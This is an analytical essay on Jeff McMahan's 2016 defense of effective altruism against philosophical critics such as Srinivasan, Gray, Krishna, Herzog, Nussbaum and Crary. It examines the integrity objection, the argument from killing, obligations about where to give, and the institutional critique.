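# Jeff McMahan's defense of effective altruism against its philosophical critics

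## McMahan, the essay and the critics it answers

Jeff McMahan, then White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, published the eight-page essay *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* in August 2016. Effective altruism is the project of finding out how to help others most with the resources one has and acting on the answer, as well as the movement that grew up around that project. McMahan replies to four philosophers who had recently attacked it in print, Amia Srinivasan, John Gray, Nakul Krishna and Lisa Herzog, and to a fifth, Martha Nussbaum, who in 1997 had attacked a book with a similar message. He argues that these critics mostly repeat old objections to utilitarianism, that effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism, and that the case for effective altruism therefore still stands. He also accuses them of mocking more than they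 argue. The only criticisms he finds forceful come from development economists.

### The movement in 2015

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give away at least 10 per cent of their income. MacAskill promised to donate everything he earned above £20,000 a year, and Ord everything above £18,000. By the time Srinivasan (2015) wrote about the movement in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the charity had collected more than $400 million in pledges. MacAskill had also set up 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that drew some disapproval for steering graduates into banking so that they could give more. The movement also included GiveWell, which evaluates charities, Animal Charity Evaluators, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz.

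MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015) set out the reasoning. He measures benefits, roughly, in quality-adjusted life-years, where one unit is a year lived in full health. In Srinivasan's example, antiretroviral drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS raise the quality of five years of life from 0.5 to 0.9 and add five more years at 0.9, a gain of 6.5 units. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 raises the quality of fifty years from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 30. MacAskill then asks what the next pound or the next worker adds, and what would have happened anyway. These questions led to the advice about banking. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a malaria charity would, at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life, save around 580 people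 who would otherwise have died. By 2015 MacAskill had partly retreated from this advice and no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm.

McMahan describes the movement's aim more narrowly, writing that most effective altruists want chiefly to prevent suffering and early death from poverty and disease where these are worst. Two manuscripts of the essay survive. The one in Oxford's archive is the standard text because it is the accepted manuscript, and it looks like the later draft. In the other, from his own website, McMahan attributes this aim to effective altruists without qualification, so he probably added the word "most" later. In the Oxford text he also concedes that many or even most effective altruists are utilitarians whose goals may shift as opportunities change, and he adds a sentence denying that the arguments he relies on require equal weight for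 everyone's well-being. He needed the concession because some effective altruists already worked on animal welfare, and talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) had dominated much of a conference the movement held at Google's headquarters in 2015.

### Utilitarianism and Williams's objection

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that one person's good counts for no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". Some utilitarians think well-being is pleasure, while others think it is the satisfaction of preferences.

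If only outcomes matter, a person is as responsible for the harm she could have prevented as for the harm she causes. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this negative responsibility. In The New York Review of Books, Gray reviewed a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and discussed a stark case from it. A guard at Auschwitz believes, correctly, that if he refuses to serve, someone more brutal may replace him. Singer accepts that a strict utilitarian would have to say that at least some such guards did not act wrongly. Gray answers that people who would refuse the post have made no error of reasoning. They refuse to be complicit in something they believe to be wrong in itself, and giving up that belief would compromise their integrity.

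Williams set out the objection behind this in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). People live by particular projects and attachments, such as a marriage, a craft or a political cause. A utilitarian has to give her own no more weight than anyone else's, and must drop them whenever that would do more good overall. Williams thought that anyone who really lived like this would be estranged from her own convictions and would have given up what makes a life worth living. This is called the integrity objection, with "integrity" meaning something closer to wholeness than to honesty. It does not depend on the complaint that morality asks for too much money. Srinivasan raises it when she writes that the more pressing trouble with utilitarianism is that "it demands the wrong things".

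### McMahan and his opponents

Williams, the source of the objection, supervised McMahan at Cambridge. McMahan had earlier studied at Oxford with Jonathan Glover and Derek Parfit. He took his doctorate in 1986 with a thesis on population theory, the branch of ethics concerned with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. He taught at the University of Illinois and at Rutgers, and held the White's chair at Oxford from 2014 to 2025.

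His best-known books are about killing. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he ties the badness of death and the wrongness of killing to the strength of a being's interest in continuing to live, which depends on its psychological connection to its own future. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues, against the political theorist Michael Walzer, that soldiers who fight an unjust war can never satisfy the moral rules for conduct in war. He returns to the ethics of killing in the 2016 essay, where his main reply to Williams's followers compares a duty to save a stranger with a duty not to kill one.

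In her review of *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*, Srinivasan objects to the book's impersonal view of ethics, its silence about the causes of global inequality and, in a passage McMahan never discusses, the movement's growing interest in the dangers of artificial intelligence. Gray, reviewing Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, predicts that effective altruism will fade like the positivist church that Auguste Comte founded in the nineteenth century. Krishna's essay "Add Your Own Egg", in The Point, is mostly a memoir of studying philosophy at Oxford and a tribute to Williams. He portrays effective altruists as campus moralists who knock on doors with pamphlets. In *Can “Effective Altruism” Really Change The World?*, Herzog (2016) complains that the movement takes social structures as given when it ought to help change them.

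Nussbaum's target was an older book, *Living High and Letting Die* by the philosopher Peter Unger, which she reviewed in *If Oxfam ran the world* (1997). McMahan co-wrote the reply that Unger published under his own name alone. He may have had a stake in the newer dispute too. Srinivasan remarks in passing that philosophers slide into absurdity, as when an argument for vegetarianism becomes a call to exterminate wild carnivores. She names nobody, but McMahan had published an article in *The New York Times* in 2010, "The Meat Eaters", that considered the gradual extinction of carnivorous species. He quotes her remark in his essay without mentioning the article.

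### The arguments McMahan relies on

McMahan finds a non-utilitarian basis for effective altruism in the work of Singer and Unger. Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" appeared in 1972, during a famine in East Bengal. In its famous example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child by wading in and muddying his clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that he must. Singer explains this judgment by the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He then argues that distance makes no moral difference, and neither does the presence of other people who could help. Since money spent on luxuries could prevent deaths from hunger and disease, he concludes that affluent people who keep spending it on luxuries are doing something wrong, much as the passer-by would be if he left the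 child to drown.

Srinivasan calls this paper a classic of contemporary utilitarianism. McMahan replies, in effect, that she has misclassified it, because Singer starts from a single intuition that almost everybody shares and asks for consistency. McMahan is surely right about the starting point, since one can reject utilitarianism entirely and still think that the child must be saved. Singer's conclusion is harder to separate from utilitarianism. Gray quotes him as finding no logical place to stop until giving more would harm oneself and one's family as much as it would help the recipients. That sets a donor's losses against a stranger's gains one for one, which looks much like giving equal weight to everyone's well-being, though McMahan insists that Singer's argument neither presupposes nor implies any such thing. His best defense is that "comparable moral importance" leaves open how to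 compare. Someone who gives extra weight to her own children can then accept the principle and stop giving sooner, but this reading makes the principle less demanding than Singer took it to be.

Unger's book, published in 1996, makes the same kind of case more systematically by comparing pairs of examples. In one pair, a driver leaves a man with a badly wounded leg at the roadside because the blood would ruin the upholstery of a cherished old car, and someone else throws away an appeal from UNICEF, though a $100 check would save many children. Most people condemn the driver but excuse the person who throws away the appeal. Unger argues that none of the differences between the cases could justify judging them so differently, and concludes that our own values require us to give most of what we have. He says he doesn't rely on any particular moral theory, which is why his argument suits McMahan's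 purpose.

McMahan says critics must show that these arguments are mistaken before they are entitled to disdain them. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, had already found a serious problem in Unger's book. In the last chapter, Unger holds that the meaning of moral words varies with the context of discussion. He admits that, on this view, it is "perfectly correct" in ordinary conversation to say that we have no obligations to distant children. Feldman argues that this admission undermines the previous six chapters and that the available ways out all fail. The objection does not affect Singer's argument, and a reader could keep Unger's examples while rejecting his theory of meaning. Still, Unger's book gives McMahan weaker support than he suggests.

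### The charge of bad faith

In his first sentence, McMahan calls the philosophers' commentaries "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". He promises not to speculate about the psychology behind this, but comes close to doing so near the end, when he calls the mockery "suggestive of bad faith". His reasoning seems to be that none of the critics, so far as he knows, rejects the goal of relieving extreme poverty, and that people who share a goal but differ over means would ordinarily try to correct one another's mistakes. Because these critics instead enjoy ridiculing people who make real sacrifices for the goal, he seems to doubt that they are motivated by concern for the poor.

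Gray's review fits the description fairly well. Several of the effective altruists in Singer's book gave a kidney to a stranger, and one agonized over whether she could justify buying ice cream. Gray writes that many will see in such cases "lives deformed by a simple-minded and disputable theory". Herzog is earnest throughout and doesn't fit the description at all. She grants that effective altruists are right to ask what people support and why. Even Nussbaum, whom McMahan ranks as the most sneering of the critics, replied to Singer's defense of Unger in a letter to the London Review of Books by saying that he was defending the parts of the book she had praised.

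At least one effective altruist read Srinivasan more favorably than McMahan does. When her review came out in 2015, this reader, writing for fellow members in an online discussion, called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time. The writer noted that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing, and admitted that it would take some effort not to be defensive. Despite having every motive to see contempt in the review, the writer saw a serious attempt to understand. Not everyone agreed, and one participant called her treatment of AI risk disingenuous. McMahan's own evidence is also thin in places. He cites her remark that the results of MacAskill's number-crunching are "sometimes satisfyingly counterintuitive" as proof that she thinks merely stating his views makes them ridiculous. But she follows the remark with a plain report of findings on deworming,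 eggs and Fairtrade coffee, and disputes none of them.

He also complains of "moral exhibitionism", meaning critics' mentions in parentheses of how much they give. He names no one, but Srinivasan and Krishna both mention their giving in parentheses. Srinivasan says she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly halfway through MacAskill's book, and Krishna says he was happy to sign away 10 per cent of his income. These remarks could be boasts, but they could just as well be evidence of good faith, since each shows a critic acting on the goal that McMahan says they share, and Srinivasan offers hers as a concession that the book's cheerful style works.

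Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, repeats the complaint, referring to "the vituperative critics cited in McMahan" and remarking that such people never call effective altruism a great idea and then suggest how to do it better. Unlike McMahan, Chappell concludes that the critics must reject the movement's principles, since so much hostility would make no sense if they differed only about how to apply them. If that is right, the first premise of McMahan's inference is false. The critics may want the poor to be helped and still sincerely reject the idea that one should aim to do the most good, as Krishna explicitly does. Contempt for an idea one thinks corrupting is unpleasant but not insincere. Chappell also suspects less creditable motives, such as the discomfort of well-off academics whom the movement asks to give money. Some critics may have such motives, but that would have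 no bearing on whether Williams was right.

Alice Crary, one of the critics, acknowledges "even some mockery" from the left in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), but thinks that effective altruism has "mostly gotten a pass". So both sides agree, at least in part, that there has been mockery. It can reasonably affect how far a reader trusts a reviewer to summarize an opponent fairly, but drawing further conclusions from it is risky, as comments about McMahan's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrate. One commenter concluded that all criticisms of the movement rely on some rhetorical trick, and proposed a web page listing the tricks so that nobody would need to answer each critic individually. Another, who thinks it probably obligatory to give to the kind of charities that GiveWell recommends but doubts that morality is impartial, agreed with McMahan about the tone and admitted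 having been guilty of it. But this commenter thought that McMahan had misunderstood the critics' position. They did not believe that morality was impartial, so they were not asking to be excused from an impartial morality.

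## Can personal projects limit the duty to help strangers?

### Effective altruism without utilitarianism

McMahan's quickest answer to Williams's followers is that Singer and Unger argue from ordinary convictions, not from utilitarianism, and this is largely right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, an argument that starts from Singer's pond cannot establish the full utilitarian conclusion. It would have to start from a case in which you could save the child only by giving up something like both your legs, and people disagree about whether you would be obliged to do so. The pond case can support a duty to give much more than most people give, which someone who believes in rights, or in special duties to family, can accept. Chappell accordingly describes the philosophy behind effective altruism as "utilitarianism minus the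 controversial bits". Helping others effectively can be one of several projects in a person's life, and she may still refuse to harm some people to help others.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary quotes McMahan as saying that effective altruism is "independent of any theoretical commitments", and calls this false. But in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan uses those words about Singer's and Unger's arguments. He says of effective altruism itself only that it has no essential dependence on utilitarianism. Crary is willing to set aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist, someone who thinks that the right acts are those with the best consequences. She objects to the view that we make the best moral judgments when we step back from our own attachments and compare outcomes from no particular standpoint. She cites Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot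 and Iris Murdoch, who worked at Oxford during and after the Second World War and allowed for the view that only people with the right sensibility can see some values. For example, an old friend may see that a remark was cruel when a stranger who heard it does not.

Crary argues that if that is how we come to know what matters, talk of doing "the most good" is confused. When justice and benevolence conflict and we rightly do what justice requires, she thinks it is a mistake to add that the outcome was morally worse. Following Foot, she treats other people's welfare as one of the ends within morality, not as an external standard for judging everything else.

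Crary is right that "any theoretical commitments" is too strong. Unger's comparisons assume that we can judge the differences between two stripped-down cases one at a time, which a follower of Murdoch would doubt. But this has weaker implications for charity than she thinks. She grants that acting rightly often means trying to improve other people's welfare, which makes some comparisons hard to avoid. Theron Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), repeats a common example in which $40,000 will either train one guide dog in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma in two thousand blind people in Africa. We can see which of these helps more without taking a view from nowhere. Pummer adds that his argument would still hold if "better" meant only what an impartially benevolent person would prefer, which is close to the end that Foot found within morality.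 Crary's objection is stronger when we compare welfare with something else, such as loyalty or justice.

Crary also thinks McMahan and other defenders misread Williams. They take him to be telling people to protect their integrity even at the cost of doing wrong, and so they dismiss the worry as self-indulgent. She concedes that this reading is widespread and that few critics have explained themselves precisely enough to rule it out. On her reading, the more serious danger is that people who abstract from their attachments lose the means of recognizing what matters and fall back on whatever moral views they already held.

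### What the critics mean by integrity

Gray (2015), in *How and how not to be good*, published in The New York Review of Books, makes two complaints that are easy to confuse. One concerns negative responsibility and the guard who refuses to serve at Auschwitz. The other concerns how effective altruists regard their own lives, which Gray says they must see "not as ends in themselves but as means to the greatest good". Julia Wise, one of the people Singer admires, illustrates this second complaint. She badly wanted children but believed that it would be immoral to have them. She changed her mind only after concluding that she would be "of more use to the world" as a hopeful parent than as "a broken-down altruist".

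Singer had anticipated the charge. He replies that effective altruists live by their values more than most people do, because their core conviction is that they should do the most good they can. Gray answers that the detachment Singer admires in them is the alienation Williams described. Singer's reply seems good enough for people who really have that conviction, but it doesn't help people whose core convictions are different.

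Krishna, in *Add Your Own Egg* (2016), writes as such a person. He accepts that evidence might lead him to reconsider what he cares about, and that some people naturally long to do the most good. But he objects to the idea that rationality condemns him for "preferring my own point of view to the universe's", or for caring about someone rather than everyone. If he wants to support guide dogs because he cares about them, he thinks his caring should count for something. Gray's account of Sidgwick gives Krishna some support. Sidgwick found it self-evident that a rational person should aim at the good of all, but equally self-evident that selfishness was reasonable, and he never reconciled the two. Gray complains that Singer relies on the principle of benevolence and leaves out this conflict. McMahan could accept all this, however, since a rational choice can still be wrong.

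Srinivasan offers the most persuasive case. You can spend a few hours consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A moderate effective altruist will let you stay with your friend if you do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks this is the wrong reason, and that you should stay because "it's your friend that is in distress", regardless of how much good you do elsewhere.

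Her other example is less convincing. MacAskill visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with obstetric fistula, an injury caused by childbirth. He hugged some of the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later decided against giving to the Fistula Foundation, the hospital's main charitable backer, because he could help more people by giving elsewhere. He wrote that it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close, and that favoring these women would be unfair to the others. Srinivasan replies that it is just as arbitrary which friends and relatives we have, and that such accidents come to matter once they are part of our lives. That is true of friends, but she suggests that even a fleeting hug or word of thanks might have the same effect. MacAskill's visit had almost none of the shared history and expectation that build up over years of friendship. The people he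 would have helped elsewhere could reasonably ask why one meeting should count so heavily against them.

McMahan sums up the critics as holding that the importance of one's projects to oneself limits how much help morality can demand. This fits Krishna fairly well but leaves out much of what Gray and Srinivasan say, and to that extent Crary's complaint is fair. Srinivasan thinks you ought to sit with your friend, not just that morality excuses you from earning money so that you can. One of Williams's own examples is similar. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it and the work will go faster. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, George surely thinks that taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may turn it down.

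### The argument from killing

McMahan's main reply is aimed at the claim that personal projects excuse people from helping. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If my being me, with my own life and projects, can cancel my moral reason to save a stranger, it can also cancel my reason not to kill her, provided that killing her matters as much to my projects as avoiding the rescue would.
2. It cannot cancel my reason not to kill her.
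3. So it cannot cancel my reason to save her.

McMahan states only the first step, and with some caution ("it seems"), but he plainly has the others in mind. If the argument works, the critics' case would count against every burdensome moral demand, including those they accept.

Ord had already made a similar point, in a remark that Krishna quotes. Ord describes a man falsely convicted of murder who can escape execution only by killing a guard. Morality forbids him to do it, even though he will die if he obeys. Ord then points out that we can save a thousand people, and says that anyone who declines must think it permissible to value himself more than a thousand times as much as he values strangers. Krishna dislikes the tone, and the picture of morality as a tyrant who demands and permits things. He doesn't say whether the prisoner may kill the guard. Presumably he thinks not, in which case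 he needs to explain why losing one's life doesn't excuse killing when much smaller losses excuse a failure to help.

Step 2 is secure enough. Some philosophers think it is sometimes too demanding to forbid people to kill even to save their own lives, but hardly anyone thinks a person may kill to protect a career. The problem is step 1, because a burden that outweighs a weak reason does not always outweigh a strong one. A headache may excuse you from a lunch you promised to attend, but not from giving evidence at a murder trial. If the reason not to kill is much stronger than the reason to save, my projects could outweigh the reason to save without outweighing the reason not to kill. Gray in particular has no reason to accept step 1, since he rejects negative responsibility and thinks people show integrity by refusing to take part in killing.

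The critics still need a theory that explains why personal projects excuse some failures to help but not all. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, shows how hard it is to find one. Thomas Nagel holds that someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practice, even though other people have little or no reason to care whether she does. If her reason outweighs the needs of strangers, that would explain why she may keep practicing. But Kagan asks how she could then also be permitted to give up the piano and help them, as we ordinarily think she is.

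In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler avoids this difficulty with what he calls an agent-centered prerogative, which permits people to give extra weight to their own interests but doesn't require them to. In a simple version with made-up numbers, you would lose 5 units of well-being by saving a stranger who would otherwise lose 40. An impartial view requires you to save her. But if you may multiply your own losses by 10, your loss counts as 50, which is more than her 40, so you may refuse. You may still save her, because you don't have to use the multiplier.

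Kagan objects that a prerogative like this permits people to do harm as well as to allow it. Suppose you can avoid losing 5 only by killing the stranger, who would lose 40. Your loss again counts as 50, which is more than hers, so the prerogative permits you to kill her. This is a numerical version of McMahan's step 1, and it succeeds against a bare prerogative.

The obvious repair is to give extra weight to harm that you inflict. If such harm counts 20 times over, killing the stranger counts as 800 against your 50, so it is forbidden. Refusing to save her still counts as 40 against 50, so it remains permissible. The repair also deals with Ord's prisoner. If his own life is worth 40 to him, he may count it as 400, which falls well short of the 800 on the guard's side. He may let one stranger die rather than give up his life, but he must give it up if doing so would save eleven, because their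 440 exceeds his 400. Pummer notes that on Scheffler's view, any sacrifice becomes compulsory if it would do enough good. So a defender of the prerogative can agree with Ord that nobody may value himself a thousand times as much as a stranger, while holding that ten times is permissible.

Scheffler cannot justify the 20 because, as Bennett explains in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, he accepts prerogatives but rejects restrictions on how we may promote the good. A familiar defense is that a killer takes away a life the victim would have kept if the killer had never existed, while someone who fails to rescue her leaves her no worse off than if he had been elsewhere. That seems to be a real difference, though philosophers disagree about whether it matters that much. But it concerns what happens to the victim, not the killer's projects. Critics who want personal projects to excuse failing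 to save people but not killing them must therefore rely on a reason that the integrity objection doesn't provide.

David Sobel pushes the point further in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. When we say that it would be asking too much of Joe to give up a kidney, we count what he would lose and ignore what someone else will lose without it. Sobel argues that this already assumes that the costs a moral view requires people to bear matter more than the costs it allows to befall them, so the demandingness objection has no independent force. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that some demanding duties require a person only to let something happen. The prisoner's duty to spare the guard is demanding, even though it requires him only to allow his own death. This shows that how demanding a duty is can be separated from whether it concerns doing or allowing harm, but the critics still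 have to explain why killing is worse than letting die.

### Choosing where to give

When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died, she left an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion, most of it to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. She had deleted a clause about medical care for the poor. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) asks whether she acted wrongly. He thinks she had no moral title to most of the money, and that it arguably ought to have gone wherever it would do the most good. Giving away the part that was morally hers was supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. The harder question is how it could be wrong to give that part to dogs if she was free to give it to nobody.

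McMahan addresses this with another of Kagan's examples, in which someone runs into a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird. She can carry only one out, and she takes the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, even though she had no duty to go in. The danger would have excused her from saving the child, but once she is inside she has already faced it, and saving the child would require almost no further sacrifice.

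He then changes the building so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and the rescuer has time to go in only once. Now she has to choose before she takes any risk, and if she goes in for the bird, she never has a chance to save the child without further risk. The explanation of why she acted wrongly in Kagan's version no longer applies. McMahan concludes that someone who has not yet made the sacrifice may generally choose the option that prevents the lesser harm. Most charitable giving is like this, since donors choose a charity before they part with their money. McMahan calls himself an advocate of effective altruism and admits that the conclusion will disappoint people like him. He also finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may go in for the bird.

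Pummer takes a stricter view. In his main example, one runaway train is heading toward a single stranger and another toward a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by sacrificing an arm. He argues that you may keep your arm, but that if you are going to sacrifice it, it would be wrong to save the one rather than the hundred. This is hard to deny, and it is awkward for McMahan, because here too you choose before you make the sacrifice. Pummer's reason is that you would be deliberately refusing to do something much better that required no greater sacrifice. He draws a general principle from this: it is wrong to do much less good than you could when the better act requires no greater sacrifice from you and other things are equal.

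McMahan's resistance comes from a different kind of case, in which a racist is willing to make a great sacrifice to save a white person. He could also save a black person with no further sacrifice, but he refuses. If saving only the white person is impermissible, and he will not save both, it seems that he must save nobody. McMahan cannot believe that morality requires letting the white person die because of the racist's attitudes. He suggests that saving only the white person might be wrong without being impermissible, though he isn't confident that this is coherent. He thinks the same might be said of giving to a less effective charity, but finds it less plausible there.

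Pummer and McMahan agree more when donors have attachments. Pummer counts damage to a person's projects and relationships as a sacrifice, so he allows that someone who cares deeply about blindness may give to a blindness charity even if another cause would do slightly more good. McMahan similarly thinks Helmsley's fondness for dogs makes giving to people a greater sacrifice for her. Pummer disagrees with him about how much this can excuse. If you would lose an arm by saving either the hundred or the one, and saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, it would still be wrong to save the one. A slight preference for dogs is likewise no excuse, and a donor devoted to blindness has no excuse for choosing a blindness charity that does far less good than another. Pummer also suspects that damage to projects alone excuses less than pain or injury does, which is nearly the opposite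 of what Williams's admirers would expect.

Pummer's position gives effective altruists an answer to Srinivasan's dilemma, which is that they either require us to do the most good possible, a radical demand, or ask us to make things better, which every decent person already accepts. His position is less demanding than the first option because it leaves people free to keep their money, within limits. It is also more contentious than the second because it condemns some of the gifts people might make. Pummer put the matter to at least three hundred people, and he estimates that about half found it plausible that anyone who may keep a sum may give it to whichever charity she likes.

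McMahan's chapter, by contrast, concedes much to the critics. If he is right, MacAskill could permissibly have given to the Fistula Foundation, and Krishna may support guide dogs. McMahan also assumes throughout that a large enough personal sacrifice can release someone from a duty to save a stranger, which the argument from killing appears to rule out. He presented a first draft in February 2015, so the chapter does not reflect a change of mind after the 2016 essay. A more charitable reading of the essay is that he was challenging the critics to say how much a person's own life can excuse, and why it does not excuse killing, a challenge he also needs to answer. In a section added in proof, he worries that his reasoning would let a rescuer choose a harmful method over a harmless one that is equally effective and no more burdensome. He counts this against his reasoning because it conflicts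 with a constraint on harming. Someone who accepts such a constraint cannot assume, as step 1 does, that whatever excuses a failure to save would also excuse killing.

He does not, however, make the concession in Srinivasan's terms. In the chapter, a donor's attachment matters because giving it up would be a sacrifice for her. Srinivasan argued that the bereaved friend's distress is itself the reason to stay, regardless of how leaving would affect you.

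McMahan ends by proposing another strategy, which he finds plausible but does not carry out. Effective altruists could try to show that morality is more demanding than most people suppose, so that much less of what we do for others is optional. In the numerical example, you may refuse to save the stranger only if your own losses count for at least eight times as much as hers. If effective altruists could show that the multiplier is below eight, you would have a duty to save her, and the ban on killing would not change.

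## Individual giving and institutional reform

### What if everyone gave?

Nussbaum agreed with Unger that we owe strangers far more than we usually think, but she asked what would happen if all his affluent readers obeyed him and gave most of what they own to groups like Oxfam and UNICEF. Both charities would become enormously rich. Religious groups would stop their charitable work, many universities would close, and governments could no longer pay for welfare because so much property was no longer privately owned. Governments would soon hand more and more of their operations to Oxfam. She concluded that something must be wrong with the advice.

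McMahan says he co-wrote Unger's letter in reply because Unger did not trust himself to be temperate. In the letter, Unger said his advice was for one reader "in the world as it is", where Oxfam America, the American fund for UNICEF and the charity Care together received less in private donations than Harvard. He assumed that most affluent people would go on giving little or nothing even after the book had its full effect. He granted that coordinated action by institutions would be "vastly more efficient", but thought that a single person could still do a great deal until that happened.

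Nussbaum and Unger were answering different questions. Nussbaum asked what would happen if everyone followed Unger's advice to give away most of what they have, while Unger asked what one person should do given what others will do. If everyone became a doctor, nobody would grow food, but a student from a town without a doctor may still have an excellent reason to study medicine. Unger's advice even passes Nussbaum's test if it includes his assumption that few others give, because it would then stop applying long before Oxfam owned everything. But this makes the advice depend on a forecast of other people's behavior, and some readers can change that behavior.

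### The charge that effective altruists take institutions as given

Srinivasan and Herzog revived Nussbaum's complaint that Unger was not interested in politics. Srinivasan calls effective altruism "profoundly individualistic" because its calculations assume that everyone else will carry on as usual. She says MacAskill does not address the deep sources of misery, such as international finance, debt, war and the exploitation of labor. McMahan quotes Herzog as saying that human beings design and maintain the present institutions, so it is up to us, collectively, to reform them. She thinks effective altruists miss this because they concentrate on the rational choices of individuals within the current system.

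Srinivasan concedes that nothing in the theory requires this. Effective altruists are committed to whatever would do the most good, which might turn out to be anti-capitalist revolution. One could even earn money to fund it, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx. She also reports that some effective altruists had taken up immigration reform, and that MacAskill had estimated the value of a career in politics. Historically, about one in thirty politically ambitious Oxford students of philosophy, politics and economics had become members of Parliament. Using that rate and some conservative assumptions about the resources a member controls, he valued one student's attempt at £8 million, enough to justify it.

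Srinivasan doubts that anyone could do the same calculation for a revolutionary, because it would mean putting a value and a probability on "an unrecognisably different world". She argues that as the figures become less certain, the calculation becomes less useful and we rely more on common sense, so effective altruists have less to add on the largest problems. This is a better objection than the charge of individualism, and McMahan does not answer it.

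### McMahan's replies

In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan accepts much of Srinivasan's description but denies that it amounts to a fault. He writes that he is neither a community nor a state and can determine only what he himself will do. He could devote his efforts to changing his own state's institutions or the global economy, but he thinks this might give him a substantially lower chance of making a difference to badly off people than helping them directly.

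Suppose a donation could either save one life directly or slightly raise the chance of a reform that would save 100,000 lives. We can compare the options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the donation raises the chance of reform by 1 in 200,000, it saves half a life in expectation, so direct aid is better. If it raises the chance by 1 in 50,000, it saves two lives in expectation, so reform is better. The choice therefore depends on both the probability and the number of people the reform would help. But nobody can tell from looking at a political campaign whether the chance is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 200,000.

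McMahan also says that it is obviously better if some people give direct aid while others work for political change. This division of labor seems sensible, but it does not settle which group a particular donor should join. If nearly everyone has chosen direct aid, the next person may do more good in politics.

McMahan then compares the critics to someone who condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of trying to eliminate its causes. Berkey, a philosopher at Wharton, later used a similar case of a wounded soldier in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. McMahan's comparison works against anyone who thinks reform is the only acceptable option, but Srinivasan can hardly think so, since she has donated to GiveDirectly herself. The comparison is also less helpful to donors than it looks, because a doctor gives up little by staying at the hospital when his training is of little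 use in diplomacy, whereas a donor's money can pay for either kind of work.

McMahan's remaining reply is that he expects people to do nothing about poverty themselves if the critics persuade them that communities, classes and states are the right agents to deal with it. He may be right, although Herzog's "up to us" sounds more like an invitation to join in. Even if some people would use the critics' view as an excuse, it could still be true.

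### Can effective altruists simply accept the criticism?

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. If your efforts would help bring about a major reform, supporting it may well be the most effective thing you can do, and effective altruists can recommend it. If too few others will support the reform for your efforts to matter, it seems unreasonable to spend money on it while people have urgent needs you could meet. Berkey allows that the evidence might favor putting most of our resources into reform, especially reforms less radical than revolution, because they are easier to achieve and less risky.

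He also points out, as the critics had not, that global reform takes a long time, particularly when those who profit from injustice resist it, so many of the people it helped would not be those a donation could help today. We might be justified in putting future people first, but Berkey thinks respect for the people who are poor now cannot require us to do so, and this seems right.

Chappell argues that if a critic's total evidence favors working for systemic change, the principles of effective altruism endorse it, and if it doesn't, the critic has no basis for thinking systemic change the better option. The evidence need not come from randomized trials. The record of civil rights activism, for example, might support a high estimate of the value of similar activism now. As for Srinivasan's revolutionary, Chappell replies that anyone who thinks revolution is a good idea needs at least a rough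 estimate of its value. Without one, she would be passing up the chance to save a life for a gamble that she doesn't even think is clearly favorable.

This defends the principles well, but it barely addresses a common situation in which the evidence is too poor to favor either option. If reasonable estimates run from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 50,000, the principles don't clearly support one choice, and donors are likely to fall back on whatever their advisers know how to measure. Crary gives an example from Animal Charity Evaluators. Of the eight farmed-animal groups it recommended in 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, while two aimed more at structural change. The organization explained that it had more confidence in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare improvements than of the long-term effects of trying to change the system. Its ratings may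 still have been right, but someone who always prefers the better-measured option will sometimes do less good, because more confidence in an estimate doesn't mean a larger benefit.

Chappell answers that anyone trying to do the most good must correct for this bias. He and Berkey both point out that effective altruists already fund work against existential risk, whose value is also very hard to measure. So effective altruists can support speculative projects, whether or not they judge political ones fairly.

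Crary names McMahan and Berkey among those who treat the criticism as a request to apply effective altruism more faithfully. She thinks better estimates would not answer it. People who try to transform a society are trying to change its norms, and she argues that the effects that matter do not follow "merely causal laws". Recognizing these effects takes a sensibility that she thinks a neutral standpoint rules out, and people often acquire it by attending to those who suffer the injustice. She says evaluators undervalue vegan groups in Black and Brown neighborhoods in the United States that work through churches and local markets, because their achievements are harder to count than leaflets.

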